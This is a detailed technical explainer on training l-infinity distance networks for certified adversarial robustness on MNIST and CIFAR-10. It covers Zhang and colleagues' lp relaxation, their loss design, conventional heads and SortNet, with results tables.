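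The range of p from 8 to 1000 may not be the best one, since Zhang and colleagues reused it without tuning for every experiment in their 2022 paper on Boolean functions. Increasing p more slowly helps a little. In the *Boosting* paper, which uses a different loss, they extended the second phase from 650 to 1,150 epochs, and certified accuracy at 8/255 rose from 39.61% to 40.06%. When they later trained this network for 3,000 epochs in total, certified accuracy stayed the same or fell, possibly because of overfitting.

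### Settings for Adam

Adam keeps a running average m of each weight's gradient and a running average v of its square. It changes the weight by

learning rate × m / (√v + c),

where c is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If a gradient stays the same from step to step, m and √v are equal in size and the step is close to the full learning rate, however small the gradient is. This no longer holds once the gradient is smaller than c.

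At p = 100, the second weight in the example has a gradient of size 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰. With c = 10⁻⁸, PyTorch's default, Adam would move this weight by 2.5% of the learning rate. With c = 10⁻¹⁰, the value in the 2021 recipe, it would move the weight by 72% of the learning rate. Adam can thus compensate for much of the sparsity as long as the gradients are not exactly zero. But at p = 1000, the same weight's gradient is about 10⁻⁹⁷, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero, and no choice of c can restore it.

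Zhang and colleagues explain the choice of c in the *Boosting* paper and report nearly identical results for 10⁻¹¹ and 10⁻¹². They also lower β₂, which controls how many past steps v averages over. The default of 0.999 covers roughly the last 1,000 steps, or ten epochs. Because p keeps rising, the older gradients come from a network that computed a different function, so Zhang and colleagues use 0.99, which covers about one epoch. Values of 0.98 and 0.995 also worked, with certified accuracies of about 39.5%.

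### Outputs that drift upwards

A distance is never negative, so without a bias the outputs of every layer are positive, and they grow with depth. Zhang and colleagues estimate a neuron's expected output as √(2 log d) when its input is all zeros and its d weights are drawn from a standard normal distribution. This is about 4 for a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values. Each further layer adds roughly 4, so the outputs of the fifth hidden layer are around 20.

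With such large inputs, the upper layers add almost no expressive power at the start of training. If a neuron's inputs are all close to 8 and its weights lie between −4 and 4, every difference x_i − w_i is positive, and at p = ∞ the neuron computes the largest of these differences. A stack of these layers computes only a maximum of shifted inputs, which a single layer could do. When the inputs are centred on zero, the difference with the largest magnitude can have either sign, so the absolute value makes the layer more expressive.

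Conventional networks often use batch normalization to keep outputs in a standard range by subtracting each unit's mean over the current batch and dividing by its standard deviation. Subtracting a constant does not affect the Lipschitz constant, but dividing by a standard deviation of 0.5 doubles it. Five hidden layers with this standard deviation would raise the whole network's Lipschitz constant from 1 to 32, so the same margin would certify only 1/32 of the radius.

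One could still compute a valid certificate by tracking the new Lipschitz constant, but the certified radius would be unnecessarily small. Batch normalization scales each unit by a different factor, and the largest factor determines the layer's constant, so the certificate would overestimate how fast the other units can change.

Zhang and colleagues therefore subtract only the mean, in every layer except the last. This makes the neurons' own biases redundant, so they remove them. After training, a running average of the batch means replaces the batch mean and acts as a fixed bias. An image's score then no longer depends on the other images in its batch, and the network is exactly 1-Lipschitz.

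### Deeper networks that train worse

Even with the relaxation and mean subtraction, additional layers eventually lower accuracy on the training images. Overfitting cannot explain this, since it would raise training accuracy. Zhang and colleagues compared networks of different depths on unaltered CIFAR-10 images, starting either from normally distributed weights or from weights that make each hidden layer copy its input:

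| Layers | Training images: normal weights | Training images: copying layers | Test images: normal weights | Test images: copying layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 63.01% | 65.93% | 55.76% | 56.56% |
| 6 | 63.46% | 65.51% | 55.85% | 56.80% |
| 7 | 63.82% | 66.58% | 56.77% | 57.06% |
| 8 | 63.46% | 67.11% | 56.72% | 56.64% |
| 9 | 61.57% | 67.52% | 55.94% | 57.01% |
| 10 | 58.72% | 68.84% | 55.04% | 57.18% |

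The remedy follows an idea from residual networks, which add each layer's input to its output so that a deep network can behave like a shallow one. In a distance net, this addition could double a layer's Lipschitz constant. A distance neuron can instead copy one of its inputs if the weight for that input is set far from the input's value.

Zhang and colleagues first draw all weights from a standard normal distribution. In every layer with as many outputs as inputs, they then set the weight between input j and neuron j to −10. Neuron j outputs input j plus 10, and subtracting the mean removes the 10, leaving a copy of input j. The copy is also accurate at p = 8, where, for an input of zeros, the other 5,119 weights raise the neuron's output only from 10 to about 10.01.

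In the six-layer network, the first and last layers keep their random weights and the other four start by copying their inputs, so the network initially behaves like one with two layers. Training has to move the copying layers away from this state. At p = 8, a difference of size 1 receives only about a ten-millionth of the gradient that the copied input receives, which is another reason to use a very small c in Adam.

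With copying layers, training accuracy rises almost steadily with depth. The ten-layer network gains ten points in training accuracy over the same network with normal weights, but only about two points in test accuracy. Increasing the depth from five to ten layers with copying adds only 0.62 points on test images and 2.91 on training images. The comparison does not include certified accuracy, so it gives little reason to expect much more robustness from a deeper network.

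### Weight decay that matches the distance

Weight decay shrinks the weights slightly at each training step. In its ordinary form it penalises the squared ℓ2 norm of the weights, which makes sense for a conventional neuron because |w·x| is at most ‖w‖₂·‖x‖₂. A smaller ℓ2 norm therefore limits the neuron's output. For a distance neuron, the corresponding bound is

‖x − w‖∞ ≤ ‖x‖∞ + ‖w‖∞,

so the largest absolute weight is the relevant quantity. Ordinary weight decay also pulls all the other weights towards zero, a value with no special role in a distance neuron.

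Zhang and colleagues instead penalise the squared ℓp norm, with the same p as in the distance at that point in training. The change to each weight is

Δw_i = −λ · (|w_i| / ‖w‖_p)^(p−2) · w_i,

where λ is 0.005 and includes the factor of 2 from the derivative of the square. At p = 2 the bracket has exponent zero, and the formula becomes ordinary weight decay. As p grows, the decay concentrates on the largest weight.

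For the weights (4, 2, 1, 1) at p = 8, the decay rate is almost exactly λ for the first weight, 0.016λ for the second and 0.0002λ for the other two. In a layer initialized to copy its input, the largest weight in magnitude is the −10 on the diagonal, so the decay acts almost entirely on that weight and gradually weakens the copying. Ordinary decay would weaken it too, but would also shrink thousands of other weights at the same rate.

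### Which measures matter

Zhang and colleagues tested the measures on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 by adding them one after another. PGD accuracy here means accuracy under a 20-step attack.

| Training | Accuracy on unaltered images | PGD accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ distance throughout | 28.21% | 8.42% | 7.02% |
| With ℓp relaxation | 55.63% | 35.28% | 32.56% |
| With relaxation and copying layers | 56.15% | 35.96% | 32.71% |
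| With relaxation, copying layers and ℓp weight decay | 56.80% | 37.46% | 33.30% |
| With relaxation, copying layers and ordinary weight decay | 53.64% | 32.12% | 29.01% |

The relaxation accounts for 25.54 of the 26.28 points gained in total. Without it, the network correctly classifies only 28% of unaltered images, so a loose certificate cannot be the main problem.

Copying layers add 0.15 points and ℓp weight decay adds 0.59. Zhang and colleagues do not report how much these results vary between runs. In the *Boosting* paper, which used a different loss, the standard deviation of certified accuracy over five runs of the same architecture was 0.14 to 0.37 points for settings that trained stably. If the variation here is similar, the gain from copying layers could easily be chance, while the gain from ℓp weight decay is probably real but small. The 3.70-point drop from ordinary weight decay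 is much too large to be chance. In a six-layer network of this kind, avoiding ordinary weight decay matters more than adding the ℓp version.

The experiment adds the measures in only one order and at only one depth. Copying layers may be more useful in a ten-layer network, and they help considerably when a conventional head follows the distance layers. Every row of the comparison includes mean subtraction, so the size of its contribution is unknown.

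### Later changes to the training

Later versions of the recipe kept the relaxation but dropped some of the other measures. *Boosting* kept the copying layers and mean subtraction, left out ℓp weight decay, and raised the initial learning rate to 0.03. It reached a certified accuracy of 40.06%, so a good result does not require weight decay. Most of the improvement over 33.30% came from a new loss, designed because the relaxed network has a large Lipschitz constant early in training.

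The 2022 paper introduced SortNet, a more general network whose neurons use all the sorted differences instead of only the largest. Zhang and colleagues trained it with the same relaxation and mean subtraction, but with normally distributed weights and no weight decay on the sorting neurons. SortNet reached a median certified accuracy of 40.08% over eight runs at 8/255. It evidently doesn't need copying layers, but this doesn't show that an ℓ∞-distance net can do without them, because SortNet's training also differs in another way.

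At each training step, SortNet's training removes every hidden unit with a fixed probability ρ, and each neuron in the next layer takes the maximum over the remaining ones. This random masking spreads the gradient even at p = ∞. If ρ = 0.3 and the differences are again (0.5, −0.4, 0.2, 0.1), the first one determines the output in 70% of cases. The second does so in 21%, when the first is missing and the second is not. Averaged over many masks, the gradient with respect to the input is

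(0.7, −0.21, 0.063, 0.019).

The second and third entries are larger than at p = 8 without masking, and the absolute entries sum to less than 1. Masking therefore reduces sparsity without raising the Lipschitz constant, which the ℓp relaxation cannot do. Zhang and colleagues still combined it with the relaxation and did not report how well masking works alone. The *Boosting* paper lists better optimization algorithms for non-smooth networks with sparse gradients as future work.

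## Choosing the loss while the Lipschitz constant is relaxed

With the 2021 recipe, an ℓ∞-distance net certified 33.30% of CIFAR-10 test images at ε = 8/255, although such a network can in principle certify every training image. In the *Boosting* paper, Zhang and colleagues traced much of the shortfall to the hinge loss, which works badly with the ℓp relaxation. They replaced it with a mixture of two losses whose proportions change as p rises, and the same architecture then reached 40.06%.

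### Why the hinge loss fails

The hinge loss for one image is

max(θ − margin, 0),

where θ is a chosen threshold. An image stops contributing to the loss once its margin exceeds θ. A 1-Lipschitz network certifies an image at ε if the margin exceeds 2ε, so θ should be a little larger than 2ε, which is 16/255 for ε = 8/255. The 2021 recipe used 80/255, five times as much. The code that Zhang and colleagues published with the *Boosting* paper, *L inf dist net v2*, includes a command for this baseline. It expresses the threshold as a training ε of 0.1569, or 40/255, next to a test ε of 8/255.

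After training with these settings, only 1.62% of the training images had a margin above θ. When Zhang and colleagues extended training to 4,000 epochs, the share was still below 2.5%. Part of the reason is that some images cannot reach the threshold of 80/255, or about 0.314. The two closest CIFAR-10 training images of different classes are about 0.212 apart, so a 1-Lipschitz network cannot give both of them a margin above 0.212. But this limit affects only images with such a close neighbour in another class.

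If nearly all margins are below θ, taking the maximum with zero has no effect, and the average loss is approximately

θ − (average margin).

The threshold is now an added constant that no longer affects the gradient, so training maximizes the average margin whatever ε is. Suppose ε = 8/255, so that each image needs a margin above 0.063 to be certified. For two images, margins of 0.07 and 0.07 certify both, while margins of 0.01 and 0.15 certify only one. Yet this loss is lower for the second pair, because its average margin is 0.08 rather than 0.07. A hinge loss with θ = 16/255 would rank the pairs correctly, with an average loss of 0 for the first and 0.026 for the second.

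Lowering the threshold, the obvious remedy, reduced certified accuracy on test images. For thresholds of 6ε and below, it also reduced certified accuracy on training images, which rules out overfitting as the explanation. Zhang and colleagues also searched for the best hinge threshold at other values of ε on CIFAR-10, and found 32/255 (eight times 2ε) for ε = 2/255 and 128/255 (four times 2ε) for ε = 16/255.

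### The Lipschitz constant at finite p

Small thresholds fail because the network is far from 1-Lipschitz during most of the relaxation. Suppose every input of an ℓp-distance neuron changes by at most t, and call the vector of changes δ. By the triangle inequality, the neuron's output changes by at most

‖δ‖_p ≤ (d · t^p)^(1/p) = d^(1/p) · t,

where d is the number of inputs. Equality holds when all the differences between inputs and weights have the same size and all of them grow by t. The L∞ Lipschitz constant of a layer is therefore at most d^(1/p), and the constants of successive layers multiply. If all L layers have d inputs, the bound for the whole network is d^(L/p).

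In the CIFAR-10 network, the first layer has 3,072 inputs and the other five have 5,120 each. At p = 8, the bound is

3072^(1/8) × 5120^(5/8) = 2.73 × 208 ≈ 568.

The same calculation gives 1.05 at p = 1000. Because p is in the exponent, the bound falls very quickly at first, from 23.8 at p = 16 to 4.9 at p = 32.

With a Lipschitz constant of 568, a margin of 80/255 guarantees a radius of only 0.07/255. During the first 100 epochs, while p stays at 8, an image can therefore pass the threshold and still lie very close to the decision boundary. Its loss is then zero, so the loss no longer pushes it away from the boundary. A margin of 80/255 guarantees a certificate at 8/255 only if the Lipschitz constant is at most 5, and the bound does not fall that far until p is about 32.

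As p rises, the scores change more slowly with the image and the margins shrink. Zhang and colleagues found that the share of training images above the threshold dropped sharply as soon as p began to rise and never recovered during the relaxation. They argue that the early phase matters so much because gradients later become too sparse to move the weights to a better solution.

The hinge loss thus needs a large θ early in training, when p is small and images pass the threshold too easily. Late in training, when p is large, hardly any image passes a threshold that large, so the loss measures only the average margin. One could instead shrink θ in proportion to the Lipschitz bound, but the *Boosting* paper does not test this. It would require a good estimate of the constant, because if the bound were several times too high, most images would again fail to pass the threshold.

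### Measuring the constant with an attack

The value 568 is an upper bound, and a trained network could have a much smaller constant. To check this, Zhang and colleagues took fully trained networks, set p back to 8 without changing the weights, and attacked each test image with perturbations of at most 1/255. For each class, they used 20 PGD steps to search for the largest change in that class's score. The largest change found, divided by 1/255, is a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant near that image.

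| Loss used in training | Average over test images | Largest value |
|---|---|---|
| Hinge loss | 123.5 | 168.4 |
| New loss | 121.5 | 183.4 |

The averages are a little over a fifth of the theoretical bound. Over six layers, 123.5 corresponds to a factor of about 2.2 per layer, compared with 2.9 for the bound. A perturbation of one brightness step can therefore change a score by about 0.48, more than the hinge threshold of 0.314.

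The experiment uses weights from the end of training, when p was infinite, so it does not measure the network during the first 100 epochs. It does show that constants above 100 occur on real images and are not just a theoretical worst case. The two losses lead to almost the same values, so the new loss does not make the relaxed network less sensitive, but it works better while the sensitivity is high.

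### The combined loss

For an image x with correct class y, the new loss is

λ · CE(s · g(x), y) + min( max(1 − margin/θ, 0), 1 ),

where g(x) is the vector of class scores and CE is the cross-entropy loss,

CE(z, y) = log(Σ_i exp(z_i)) − z_y.

Cross-entropy, the usual loss for training classifiers, falls as the correct score rises relative to the others but never reaches zero, so there is always some incentive to enlarge the margin. It suits the early phase of training because it has no fixed threshold that a large Lipschitz constant could make meaningless. But it does not depend on ε, so a loss aimed at the margin required for a certificate is more useful once the network is nearly 1-Lipschitz.

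The factor s scales the scores because a distance net cannot multiply them itself. Multiplying the scores changes the cross-entropy, although adding the same constant to each does not. A conventional network can learn a suitable scale through the weights of its last layer. If the correct class scores 0.1 higher than nine tied classes, the cross-entropy with s = 1 is 2.21, barely below the 2.30 of a network that gives all ten classes the same score. With s = 50, it is 0.06.

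Training starts with s = 1 and adjusts s along with the weights. Because s affects all the scores at once, its learning rate is a fifth of that of the weights, which keeps training stable. Multiplying all scores by the same positive number does not change which one is highest, and the certificate uses the margin of the unscaled scores, so s is not needed after training.

The other part of the formula is a clipped hinge loss. Dividing by θ gives it the value 1 at a margin of zero and 0 at a margin of θ or more. For negative margins, an ordinary hinge loss would keep growing, but the clipped version stays at 1. A misclassified image then produces no gradient through this term. Zhang and colleagues give three reasons for the clipping:

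1. Cross-entropy already trains the network to classify images correctly, and it does so better than the hinge loss because its gradient involves all the scores instead of just two.
2. Late in training, sparse gradients leave a misclassified image little chance of becoming robust, so it is better to concentrate on images that the network already classifies correctly.
3. Certified accuracy counts each failure once, however large the error. The clipped loss is also at most 1 per image, so it follows certified accuracy more closely.

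Lowering the coefficient λ shifts the emphasis from cross-entropy to the clipped hinge loss. For ε = 8/255, λ stays at 0.1 for the first 100 epochs, falls exponentially to 0.0005 over the next 1,150 epochs as p rises, and is zero for the last 50. The table shows the Lipschitz bound and λ falling together. The fourth column is 2ε times the bound, a margin large enough to certify robustness at 8/255.

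| p | Epoch | Lipschitz bound | Margin sufficient for 8/255 | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | up to 100 | 568 | 35.6 | 0.1 |
| 16 | 265 | 23.8 | 1.50 | 0.047 |
| 32 | 430 | 4.9 | 0.31 | 0.022 |
| 100 | 702 | 1.66 | 0.104 | 0.0063 |
| 1000 | 1,250 | 1.05 | 0.066 | 0.0005 |
| ∞ | 1,251 to 1,300 | 1 | 0.063 | 0 |

TRADES had already combined cross-entropy with a robustness term, but it was designed to address a possible conflict between accuracy and robustness, while Zhang and colleagues wanted to solve an optimization problem. The coupling of λ to p is specific to the relaxation.

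### The loss for one image, early and late

Suppose ε = 8/255 and θ = 48/255 ≈ 0.188, the value Zhang and colleagues chose for this ε. For simplicity, let all nine wrong classes have the same score, so the cross-entropy is log(1 + 9·exp(−s · margin)).

Early in training, p is 8, λ is 0.1 and s is close to 1. Margins can be large because the scores change quickly, so suppose the image has a margin of 3. The cross-entropy is log(1 + 9·exp(−3)) = 0.37, which λ reduces to 0.037. The clipped hinge term is zero because 3 is far above θ. An ordinary hinge loss would also be zero, so it would not increase the margin, even though the image's guaranteed radius is only 3/(2 × 568), or about 0.7/255. The cross-entropy term still pushes the margin up.

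Late in training, p is 1000 and λ is 0.0005. Suppose the margin is now 0.09 and s has grown to 20. The cross-entropy is 0.91, but multiplying it by λ reduces it to about 0.0005. The clipped hinge term is 1 − 0.09/0.188 = 0.52, which is almost the entire loss. The image is already certified at 8/255, but it still produces a gradient because its margin is below θ.

The table also includes a misclassified image at each stage. The last two columns show how much each term falls per unit of additional margin, which determines how strongly that term affects the weights.

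| Stage | Margin | λ × cross-entropy | Clipped hinge | Slope of cross-entropy term | Slope of hinge term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 3 | 0.037 | 0 | 0.031 | 0 |
| Early | −3 | 0.520 | 1 | 0.099 | 0 |
| Late | 0.09 | 0.0005 | 0.522 | 0.006 | 5.3 |
| Late | −0.09 | 0.0020 | 1 | 0.010 | 0 |

In the early phase, the misclassified image has about three times as much influence as the correctly classified one. In the late phase, it has about 1/500 as much, and once λ is zero it has none. The clipped hinge loss gives the same slope to every image with a margin between 0 and θ, so it also maximizes an average margin, but only over correctly classified images whose margins are still below θ.

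### Results with the same network

Zhang and colleagues used the same networks as the 2021 paper. The new results are medians over eight runs. The 2021 paper had no results for ε = 0.1, 2/255 or 16/255, so they ran its code with the best hinge threshold they could find for each ε.

| Images | ε | Unaltered images: hinge loss | Unaltered images: new loss | Certified: hinge loss | Certified: new loss |
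|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 98.66% | 98.93% | 97.70% | 97.95% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 98.54% | 98.56% | 92.64% | 93.20% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 60.33% | 60.61% | 50.94% | 54.12% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.80% | 54.30% | 33.30% | 40.06% |
| CIFAR-10 | 16/255 | 55.05% | 48.50% | 19.28% | 29.04% |

On CIFAR-10, the gain in certified accuracy grows from 3.18 points at ε = 2/255 to 6.76 at 8/255 and 9.76 at 16/255. Zhang and colleagues expected this pattern because the hinge loss optimizes especially poorly when ε is large. On MNIST, where the older method already certified most images, the gains are below one point.

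The larger gains come with lower accuracy on unaltered images, by 2.50 points at 8/255 and 6.55 at 16/255. The network now misclassifies some images that it was unlikely to certify anyway. At 8/255, it certifies 74% of the images it classifies correctly, up from 59%. PGD accuracy at 8/255 also rose, from 37.46% to 41.84%, even though the newer evaluation used 100 attack steps instead of 20. The network has therefore become more robust, and tighter certificates alone don't explain the gain.

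The new recipe also differs in learning rate, weight decay and training length, but the longer training accounts for only 0.45 of the 6.76 points gained at 8/255. With faster routines for computing ℓp distances, 800 epochs take about 3.7 hours on one RTX 3090, according to *L inf dist net v2*. At the per-step times it reports, 1,300 epochs would take a little over six hours.

### Which part of the loss matters

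To separate the contributions, Zhang and colleagues compared five losses on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, tuning each one's settings separately. They report medians over five runs. The loss in the third row subtracts θ from the correct score before computing the cross-entropy, which gives a smooth approximation of the hinge loss.

| Loss | Best settings | Unaltered images | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | θ = 80/255 | 56.80% | 33.30% |
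| Cross-entropy | s = 1 | 55.58% | 33.23% |
| Cross-entropy with a threshold | θ = 32/255 | 53.37% | 34.91% |
| Cross-entropy and clipped hinge, constant λ | θ = 48/255, λ = 0.02 | 53.51% | 39.24% |
| Cross-entropy and clipped hinge, falling λ | θ = 48/255, λ from 0.1 to 0 | 54.30% | 40.06% |

Cross-entropy alone does no better than the hinge loss. It avoids the early problem, but without a threshold it doesn't target the margin that a certificate needs. Adding the clipped hinge loss with a constant λ raises certified accuracy by 6.01 points, and letting λ fall adds another 0.82. Most of the improvement therefore comes from combining the two losses rather than from the schedule that links λ to p.

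The hinge row matches the published 2021 result to the second decimal, which suggests that Zhang and colleagues copied it and did not retrain the network with the newer settings. The comparison also omits cross-entropy combined with an ordinary, unclipped hinge loss. The arguments for clipping are plausible, but the experiment does not show how much of the gain comes from clipping.

With a constant λ, the result depends heavily on its value. The spread is the standard deviation over the five runs, in points.

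| Constant λ | Certified | Spread of certified | Unaltered images | Spread of unaltered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% | not given | 10.0% | not given |
| 0.005 | 37.03% | 2.64 | 47.51% | 5.03 |
| 0.01 | 38.05% | 1.31 | 50.48% | 1.83 |
| 0.02 | 39.24% | 0.37 | 53.51% | 0.40 |
| 0.05 | 38.82% | 0.14 | 56.50% | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 37.67% | 0.25 | 58.99% | 0.35 |

At λ = 0, the network does no better than guessing. An untrained network misclassifies most images, and the clipped hinge loss gives no gradient for them, so training cannot start. Small positive values make results vary widely from run to run. Decreasing λ during training lets cross-entropy dominate at first without weakening the emphasis on certification later.

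With λ = 0.1, accuracy on unaltered images is 2.19 points higher than with the hinge loss, and certified accuracy is 4.37 points higher. The new method can therefore avoid the drop in ordinary accuracy seen in the main results. Someone who values accuracy on unaltered images could choose this setting, though its certified accuracy is 2.39 points below the best.

### The threshold, and training images versus new ones

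When λ falls during training, its exact start and end values hardly matter. Zhang and colleagues tried 20 combinations at 8/255. All of them certified more than 39% of the test images, and half certified more than 39.75%. The threshold has a larger effect, as these medians over three runs show:

| Threshold | Value of θ | Certified |
|---|---|---|
| 3ε | 24/255 | 35.23% |
| 4ε | 32/255 | 38.47% |
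| 5ε | 40/255 | 39.55% |
| 6ε | 48/255 | 40.06% |
| 7ε | 56/255 | 39.46% |
| 8ε | 64/255 | 39.05% |
| 9ε | 72/255 | 38.68% |
| 10ε | 80/255 | 38.31% |

Any threshold between 5ε and 8ε gives more than 39%. Even at 10ε (80/255), the threshold of the 2021 recipe, the new loss is five points better than the hinge loss. Unlike 10ε, the best threshold, 6ε (48/255), is below 0.212, so the distances between training images do not make it unreachable.

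On the training images, the best threshold is close to 2ε, as expected from a loss that works properly, because 2ε is the margin that certifies an image at ε. With the hinge loss, it was 6ε. The highest certified accuracy on training images also rose by about ten points, which supports the diagnosis that the older recipe failed mainly at optimization.

On test images, however, a threshold near 2ε works badly, and at 3ε certified accuracy is almost five points below its peak. If training stops enlarging a margin once it is sufficient, a similar new image with a slightly smaller margin fails certification. A threshold of 6ε leaves room for smaller margins on new images, but lowers certified accuracy on the training images somewhat. The safety allowance δ in the generalization bound for distance nets plays a similar role.

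The best certified accuracy thus rose by about ten points on training images but by only 6.76 on test images, so the gap between them probably widened. Since a larger θ can only trade one against the other, further progress on new images probably depends on changing the network. Zhang and colleagues used a simple fully connected network, whose structure doesn't encode which pixels are neighbours. They name architectures better suited to images as future work.

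## Extending the network with a conventional head or sorting neurons

Zhang and colleagues also changed the architecture. In 2021, they replaced the output layer of the ℓ∞-distance net with a small conventional network, called a head. In 2022, they replaced the distance neurons with sorting neurons, which use all the differences between inputs and weights instead of only the largest. On CIFAR-10, the two changes help mainly at ε = 2/255. At 8/255, a plain distance net trained with the combined loss certifies about as many images as the best of these extended networks.

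### Certifying a network with a head

An ℓ∞-distance net is 1-Lipschitz on every input, including inputs that look nothing like an image. In *Towards Certifying ℓ∞ Robustness*, Zhang and colleagues call this a strong constraint for a network that only has to behave well on real images, so they drop it for the last part of the network, the head. In their CIFAR-10 model, five distance layers turn the image into 5,120 numbers, called features. The head computes the class scores from these features using 512 hidden units and ten outputs. The hidden units use the tanh activation, which maps every number to a value between −1 and 1. Adding the head raises the number of operations per image only slightly, from 121 million to 123 million.

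Because the distance layers are 1-Lipschitz, a perturbation of size ε in the image keeps the features inside a box of radius ε around their original values. Any method that certifies a conventional network on a box can continue from there. Zhang and colleagues use interval bound propagation, whose bounds now have only two affine layers in which to loosen. The certificate for an image with correct class y takes four steps:

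1. Compute the features z with an ordinary forward pass through the distance layers.
2. Compute Wz + b for the head's first layer. The half-width of each unit's range is ε times the sum of the absolute weights in its row.
3. Apply tanh to the lower and upper bounds.
4. For each rival class j, subtract the last layer's weights for class y from its weights for class j. This gives one affine function for the lead of j over y. If its upper bound is negative for every rival, the prediction cannot change.

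Subtracting the weights in step 4 gives a tighter result than bounding the two scores separately. Suppose the features are z = (0.3, 0.1), ε = 0.05, and the head has hidden units h₁ = tanh(8z₁ − 8z₂) and h₂ = tanh(5z₁ + 5z₂ − 2). The score is h₁ + h₂ for class A and h₂ for class B.

| Unit | Value before tanh | Half-width | Bounds before tanh | Bounds after tanh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | 1.6 | 16 × 0.05 = 0.8 | 0.8 to 2.4 | 0.664 to 0.984 |
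| h₂ | 0 | 10 × 0.05 = 0.5 | −0.5 to 0.5 | −0.462 to 0.462 |

If we bound the two scores separately, A scores at least 0.664 − 0.462 = 0.202 and B at most 0.462, so the certificate fails. If we subtract B's score from A's before bounding, h₂ cancels and leaves h₁, which is at least 0.664, so the certificate succeeds.

The example also shows how a head can benefit from interval bounds. They certify A for every ε below 0.1, which is exact because at 0.1 an attacker can make the two features equal. A Lipschitz constant for the head would have to use the steepest slope of tanh everywhere, so the lead of 0.922 could fall by 16ε and the certificate would stop at 0.058. Interval bounds are tighter because they use the values of tanh near the actual features, where the curve is flatter.

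### Training the head

The training loss uses the same bounds. Let m be the vector of upper bounds from step 4, with a zero for the correct class. The loss for one image is

κ · CE(scores, y) + (1 − κ) · CE(m, y),

where CE is the cross-entropy loss and κ sets the balance between ordinary accuracy and robustness. On MNIST, κ is 0.5. On CIFAR-10 it is 0, so the network trains only on worst-case scores. The training radius is 8.8/255, a tenth larger than the radius of the test.

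Training lasts 800 epochs, with p following the 2021 schedule. The training radius grows linearly to 8.8/255 during the first 100 epochs and stays fixed once p begins to rise. The head uses ordinary weight decay, while the distance layers use ℓp weight decay.

A feature box of radius ε is guaranteed to contain the perturbed features only at p = ∞. At p = 8, the bound on the Lipschitz constant of the five distance layers is about 195, so a small perturbation could move the features far outside the box. The interval bounds therefore serve only as an objective for most of training, and can certify robustness only once p is infinite.

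### What the head gained in 2021

The table compares networks with a head to networks without one, which used the hinge loss. Fashion-MNIST consists of small grey-scale pictures of clothing. The CIFAR-10 results at 2/255 come from the 2022 SortNet paper.

| Images | ε | Unaltered images: no head | Unaltered images: head | Certified: no head | Certified: head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 98.54% | 98.56% | 92.64% | 93.09% |
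| Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 | 87.91% | 87.91% | 77.48% | 79.23% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 60.33% | 65.62% | 50.94% | 51.05% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.80% | 50.80% | 33.30% | 35.42% |

At a perturbation radius of 8/255, adding the conventional head raises certified accuracy by 2.12 points but lowers accuracy on unaltered images by 6.00 points. At 2/255, it raises accuracy on unaltered images by 5.29 points and barely changes certified accuracy.

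The gain at 8/255 may come mostly from tighter certificates. Zhang and colleagues later attacked both networks with 100 PGD steps and measured accuracies of 36.19% without the head and 36.51% with it. True robust accuracy therefore lies between 33.30% and 36.19% without the head, and between 35.42% and 36.51% with it. These ranges overlap, so the head may have barely improved robustness.

The loss also changed along with the architecture. The network with the head was trained with cross-entropy on worst-case scores, which is close to the cross-entropy with a threshold that Zhang and colleagues tested on a plain distance net in the *Boosting* paper. Compared with that plain network, the head gains only 0.51 points of certified accuracy and loses 2.57 points on unaltered images. The two networks differ in other training settings too, but much of the head's apparent advantage probably came from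 its loss.

A head also changes which training measures matter. Zhang and colleagues repeated their experiment on the 2021 recipe with the head in place, again on CIFAR-10 at 8/255:

| Training of the network with a head | Unaltered images | Certified |
|---|---|---|
| L∞ distance throughout | 37.68% | 27.76% |
| With ℓp relaxation | 37.61% | 29.71% |
| With relaxation and copying layers | 48.97% | 35.02% |
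| With relaxation, copying layers and ℓp weight decay | 50.80% | 35.42% |
| With relaxation, copying layers and ordinary weight decay | 45.34% | 32.49% |

Without the relaxation, a plain distance net certified only 7.02% of images. Adding the head avoids this collapse, probably because its affine layers send a gradient to all 5,120 features instead of one feature per score. With the head, the relaxation adds only 1.95 percentage points. Copying layers add 5.31 points with the head, compared with 0.15 in the plain network. Without copying layers, the network with a head certifies 29.71% of images, fewer than the 32.56% that the plain network certifies with the relaxation alone.

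Zhang and colleagues also added a head to a convolutional distance net, in which each neuron in the first five layers takes input from only a 3 × 3 patch of positions. It certified 34.30% of images and correctly classified 49.17% of unaltered ones, both slightly less than the fully connected network. It used 566 million operations, compared with 123 million for the fully connected network. The researchers reused the fully connected network's training settings, so other settings might have produced a better result.

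### What the head costs in simplicity

With a head, half the margin is no longer a certified radius, because nothing limits the Lipschitz constant of the head's affine layers. Interval bounds only show whether a prediction can be certified at a chosen ε, so finding the largest radius they can certify for an image requires repeating the calculation for different values of ε. Training also requires an ε chosen in advance, a schedule for increasing it and a value for κ.

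The head adds negligible computation. Certifying all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images took 1.74 seconds with it and 1.73 seconds without it, and a training epoch took 19.7 seconds either way.

In the *Boosting* paper, Zhang and colleagues raise a more fundamental doubt about whether distance neurons are the better design if a distance net needs conventional layers on top to beat other methods. With their combined loss, the plain network no longer needed those layers at 8/255, where it beat the 2021 network with a head by 4.64 points in certified accuracy and 3.50 points in accuracy on unaltered images. At 2/255, its certified accuracy was 3.07 points higher, but the network with a head was still five points better on unaltered images.

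### The sorting neuron

Like a distance neuron, a neuron in SortNet stores a vector v, but it sorts all the absolute differences |x_i − v_i| into decreasing order, y₁ ≥ y₂ ≥ … ≥ y_d, and outputs a weighted sum:

u(x) = w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + … + w_d·y_d, where |w₁| + … + |w_d| ≤ 1.

The general definition by Zhang and colleagues also allows other 1-Lipschitz activations in place of the absolute value. The neuron is 1-Lipschitz in the L∞ norm for any v, so if no input changes by more than t, the output changes by at most t.

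1. Each |x_i − v_i| changes by at most t, by the triangle inequality.
2. Each sorted value y_k also changes by at most t. Before the change, at least k of the differences are as large as y_k. Afterwards, those k differences are still at least y_k − t, so the new k-th largest value is too. Exchanging the two inputs gives the same limit in the other direction.
3. The output changes by at most |w₁|t + … + |w_d|t, which is at most t.

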